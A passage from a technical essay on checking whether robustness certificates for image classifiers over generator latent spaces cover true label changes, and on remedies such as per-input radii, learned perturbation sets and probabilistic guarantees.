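4. Mix the resulting images with control images and ask people which class they see, without revealing the intended one. Have a second group confirm any change.
5. For each code, record the length of the shortest confirmed label-changing move, which is an upper bound on the distance to the true boundary.
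6. Compare this bound with the certified radius. If the bound is no larger than the radius, the certificate enforces a wrong answer somewhere in the ball.

The certified classifier is a poor guide because its predicted label never changes inside the ball, so a search that stops only when the predicted label changes would never stop. Following its scores would not help much either, since a feature that the classifier ignores has little effect on them. A guide trained on different data is less likely to ignore the same features, and an adversarially trained one is probably best.

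In the Squiggles search, each of the 100 steps covered 1/25 of the allowed radius, so the search could travel up to four times the radius and had room to change direction. Recording the actual length of the move, instead of the radius of the ball, gives a tighter bound. People can also label a few images on the line back to the starting code to check whether a shorter move already changes the class.

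The labelling would take a little over four hours of work. Three candidate images for each of 150 codes, with five answers per image, make 2,250 answers, and each answer took 6.8 seconds on average in *SCOOTER*.

### An invented example

Suppose a class-conditional generator draws digits, and people recognise the requested digit in the images from 200 random codes. A verifier certifies the classifier on a ball of radius r = 0.5 around each of 150 of these codes. In 18 of these balls, the search finds an image that people agree shows a different digit. These numbers are invented.

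In each of those 18 balls, the classifier gives the same answer to two images with different true labels, so it must be wrong on at least one of them. At least 12% of the 150 certificates therefore cover a ball where the classifier is wrong on at least one image. The exact 95% confidence interval for 18 out of 150 is about 7.3% to 18.3%.

This interval describes the share of certificates that would fail this search if someone ran it on every certified code. Its lower end is also a reasonable lower limit on the share of wrong certificates. That share could exceed the interval's upper end, because the search can miss label changes and a strict agreement rule can reject real ones. If the search found only 60% of the balls that contain another digit, 30 of the 150 certificates (20%) would be wrong.

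The search should also cover the 50 codes without a certificate. If people confirm a label change within 0.5 of 12 of them, then 30 of the 200 codes are too close to another digit. Even a perfect classifier could then have certificates at no more than 85% of the codes, so counting all 50 against the classifier would be unfair.

A high certified share can be a sign that the classifier is wrong. If an unconditional generator produces ten digits equally often and the classifier gives each answer equally often, at most 37% of codes can be certified at this radius. If a verifier certified 75% of a large sample, the classifier would have to be giving some answers far too often.

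### Finding the cause

Some label changes occur because the region crosses a real boundary between classes. In an unconditional generator's latent space, for example, a ball can contain both a clear 7 and a clear 1 without any generator error. Other label changes are generator errors, as when a generator meant to produce 7s produces a clear 1.

The second case needs a further check, because some people write 7s that look like 1s. One can show people the real images labelled "7" that most resemble the generated picture. If they read these as 1s too, the overlap is in the data, and a more faithful generator would reproduce it. If they see clear 7s, the error probably comes from the generator.

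### A smaller radius for every code

Shrinking all the balls helps with both causes, but in a shared latent space they soon become too small to certify much. With ten equally common classes, the isoperimetric inequality implies that at least 1% of codes lie within 0.006 of another class, so keeping the share of unsuitable codes below 1% requires a radius below 0.006. If the tester picks a new radius after seeing the results, they need fresh codes for the next test, because the new radius may fit the first sample better than it fits codes in general.

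People's judgments can also set the radius in advance. Suggala and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to estimate the margin between classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 through user studies. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) developed a fuller procedure for photographs in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They altered images in eight ways, such as adding frost or changing the contrast, and scored the visible damage from 0 to 1. About 2,000 people took part. Five people saw each image for a fifth of a second and said whether it showed a car.

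The researchers then sorted the images by damage and found the point where people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals. For frost, this limit was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs but 0.61 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results held for random subsets of 60% of the images. A limit can therefore be reused for new images from the same dataset, but not for images from another dataset.

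The same procedure could use the length of a latent move instead of the damage score. It would give an upper limit on the radius rather than a safe value, because average accuracy can stay steady while a few images change class, and a certificate has to be correct for those images too.

### A separate radius for each code

A fixed radius is too large for codes near another class and needlessly small for the rest. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, propose regions that adapt to the distance between two classes. The region around an input x contains every point that is closer to x than to the other class:

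V(x) = { x′ : dist(x, x′) < dist(x′, other class) }.

In the earlier example, where the true label is the sign of z, the region around z = 0.2 contains every code above 0.1. The fixed ball of radius 0.5 extended down to −0.3, so it included codes with the other label.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that a single classifier can be constant on each of these regions and still be as accurate as the best classifier. They also prove that no other choice of regions can be larger around every input without losing accuracy. So the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from using a fixed radius.

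Learning such a classifier takes more care than learning an accurate one. A nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the k training examples closest to an input. For ordinary accuracy, k only has to keep growing as the number of training examples n grows, while remaining a shrinking fraction of n. For the vote to be correct everywhere in the regions, and not only at typical inputs, k must also grow faster than log n.

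Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, set the radius from labelled data. For each training example, they measure the distance ρ to the nearest example with a different label and require the classifier to give the same answer everywhere within cρ of that example. If c is at most 1/2, the balls around examples with different labels never overlap. They also describe a distribution with fully separated classes for which a fixed radius that is only slightly too large makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all inputs.

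Chowdhury and Urner (2022) also prove, in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, that their method is safe for training in at least one simple case. If each input's label is certain, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example still converges to the right labels when it trains on points from these balls.

However, balls that don't overlap can still contain the wrong class. Suppose the labelled codes in the sign example are 0.2 and −1. They are 1.2 apart, so the ball around 0.2 has a radius of 0.6 and crosses the true boundary at 0. More labelled codes would soon fix this in one dimension, but not in a typical latent space. For codes with 100 entries, the nearest of 10,000 random codes is typically about 11 away. Half that distance is 5.5, which is much further than most codes are from another class.

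*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports in its abstract that real image datasets are separated by class. A gap between the images in a dataset does not imply a gap in latent space, so this finding does not by itself justify choosing a large radius.

A search for label-changing moves gives a much better estimate than the distance between stored examples. One could certify each code out to half the length of its shortest confirmed move. Halving the length adds a safety margin but doesn't guarantee a single label, since the search may have missed a move less than half as long. Each code also needs its own search and human labels, which is feasible for a few hundred important codes but not for millions.

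Some certificates already use a radius that varies by input, but it depends on the classifier or on a fitted model. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), for example, fits a mixture of normal distributions to an encoder's outputs and calculates the radius from the mixture. This radius adapts to the true classes only as far as the mixture matches them.

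### Learning which changes to allow

One can start with examples of acceptable changes instead of starting with a ball and asking what it contains. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) introduced the learned sets that Wu and colleagues later verified. They train the conditional VAE on pairs of images, an original x and an altered version x̃, and limit its codes to a ball of radius ε.

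Wong and Kolter want such a set to have two properties:

- **Necessary subset.** For each real pair, the set contains an image very close to x̃.
- **Sufficient likelihood.** When the codes are random draws from the ball, images like x̃ are reasonably probable.

The first property matters for attacks and certificates, and the second for generating extra training images. A conditional VAE provably has both properties once its training loss is low enough.

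Neither property limits what else the set contains. Wong and Kolter measure this with the over-approximation error, the largest distance between x̃ and any image in the set. They show that a VAE's loss does not control this error, because an error that is tiny on average can still be large in a small region. For MNIST digits that they rotated, resized and shifted, the closest image in the set had an average error of 0.11 and the farthest had 1.03. Some of that gap is harmless, since a digit tilted to the left is far from the same digit tilted to the right, but pixel distance cannot distinguish this case from a change of digit.

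Their rule for choosing ε also favours large sets. They measure how far the code for each validation pair lies from the centre and set ε to the largest distance. For 12 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 images, such as fog and blur, this gave a radius of 28, although half of the codes lay within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. They argue that a set used for attacks should be too large rather than too small, because a small set may leave out changes an attacker could make. For a certificate that has to agree with the true labels, the preference should be reversed. In their experiment on lighting, attacks at the full radius began to cast dark shadows that obscured objects.

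The CIFAR-10 experiment also suggests a better way to choose the radius, because different kinds of damage lie at different distances from the centre. A radius of 5 includes all the images with defocus blur, motion blur or JPEG compression, but leaves out those with frost, fog or snow. If people can still recognise the blurred images but not the snowy ones, the radius can be set to 5.

A sensible third requirement would be that every image in the set keeps the class of the original. People could label the altered images before training, and the tester could search the finished set for label changes. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark built on a learned set of sheared MNIST digits. The task is to certify that a classifier is correct on the whole set, which makes sense only if the set meets this requirement.

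### Separate generators and chosen directions

Training one generator per class, as Stutz and colleagues did, removes the other classes from the latent space but doesn't prevent the generator's own mistakes.

Certificates can also conflict when real classes overlap. The generators for 7 and 1 may both produce the same ambiguous stroke, and no classifier could then satisfy the certificates around both codes, because they would require different labels for one image.

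Replacing the ball with a few chosen directions, as GCERT does, makes the region small enough for people to inspect. For a segment that extends 0.5 either way from a code, they need to check only 21 images at intervals of 0.05. The remaining risk is that the label changes between two neighbouring images. Inspecting combinations of directions quickly becomes impractical, because a grid with the same spacing in five directions has about 4 million images. The certificate also doesn't cover moves in any other direction, including some that could cause real classifier errors.

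### Guarantees that allow exceptions

The phrase "probabilistic guarantee" can refer to two different things. Wong and Kolter certify classifiers by randomised smoothing, which adds normal noise to a code many times and returns the classifier's most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, the smoothed answer is constant within

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the noise level. Because p comes from 10,000 samples, each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong about the classifier. Otherwise it covers every code in the ball, like any other latent-ball certificate.

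With 10,000 samples, this radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ, even if every sample gets the same answer. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies latent smoothing to two classifiers and finds that both are 100% accurate on the RIVAL-10 dataset, with nearly identical average certified radii. It concludes that the images lie far from decision boundaries in latent space. However, those boundaries are the classifiers' own, and the similar radii may simply reflect a cap like this.

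The other kind of guarantee covers a share of the region, like the bounds in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*. For instance, if people label 299 random images from a ball and find no change in the true label, a tester could claim that the label stays the same on at least 99% of the ball. This claim suits a system that faces random variation, but it doesn't protect against an attacker, who can search for the remaining 1%.

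It is sensible not to centre a ball on a code whose image people can't label, because no answer for that image would be right. Removing such codes from inside a ball is harder, since a verifier must be given an exact description of the region and people can label only a finite number of images. Truncation, which moves codes towards the average, is a crude substitute that also reduces variety. Even if people can label every image in a region, the region can still contain two different digits.

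A classifier that can abstain avoids some of these problems. In *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy*, Merkli, Bielik and colleagues warn that robust but wrong predictions give a false sense of safety. They train classifiers to be robust only where they are accurate, and use robustness to decide when to abstain. A good classifier would then abstain near a true boundary, because its answer is not robust there. But a classifier that ignores the difference between a 7 and a 1 is robust near the boundary between them, so it would answer instead of abstaining.

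One can change the requirement instead of the region. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* attributes the conflict between robustness and accuracy to requiring a constant output across the region, and proposes local equivariance, which lets the ideal output change with the input. Local equivariance suits a ball that crosses a boundary between true labels, but checking it there requires the true labels on both sides.

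### Which remedy fits which cause

| Remedy | Real class boundary in the ball | Generator draws the wrong class | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller radius | Helps, except very near the boundary | Helps, except very near a mistake | Each certificate covers less |
| Radius set per code | Best fit | Helps if the search finds the mistakes | A search and human labels for every code |
| One generator per class | Removes most boundaries | Does not help | More training, and conflicts where classes overlap |
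| Chosen directions | Helps if they don't affect the class | Helps if people inspect the images | No cover for other moves |
| Guarantee for a share of the ball | Allows a small overlap | Allows rare mistakes | No protection against attackers |
| Leaving out unlabelable codes | Does not remove the boundary | Removes scribbles but not clear wrong digits | Less variety |

In the invented example, suppose that 12 of the 18 label changes are between 7s and 1s, and that people also confuse the real images that resemble them. Retraining the generator would not help with these 12. The tester could shorten the radius around each of those codes, or issue no certificates for 7s and 1s. If the other six pictures don't resemble any training images of the requested digit, the generator needs repair, and a shorter radius is only a temporary fix. A repaired generator assigns different images to the same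 codes, so the old certificates and human labels no longer apply, and the tester has to start again from the first step.
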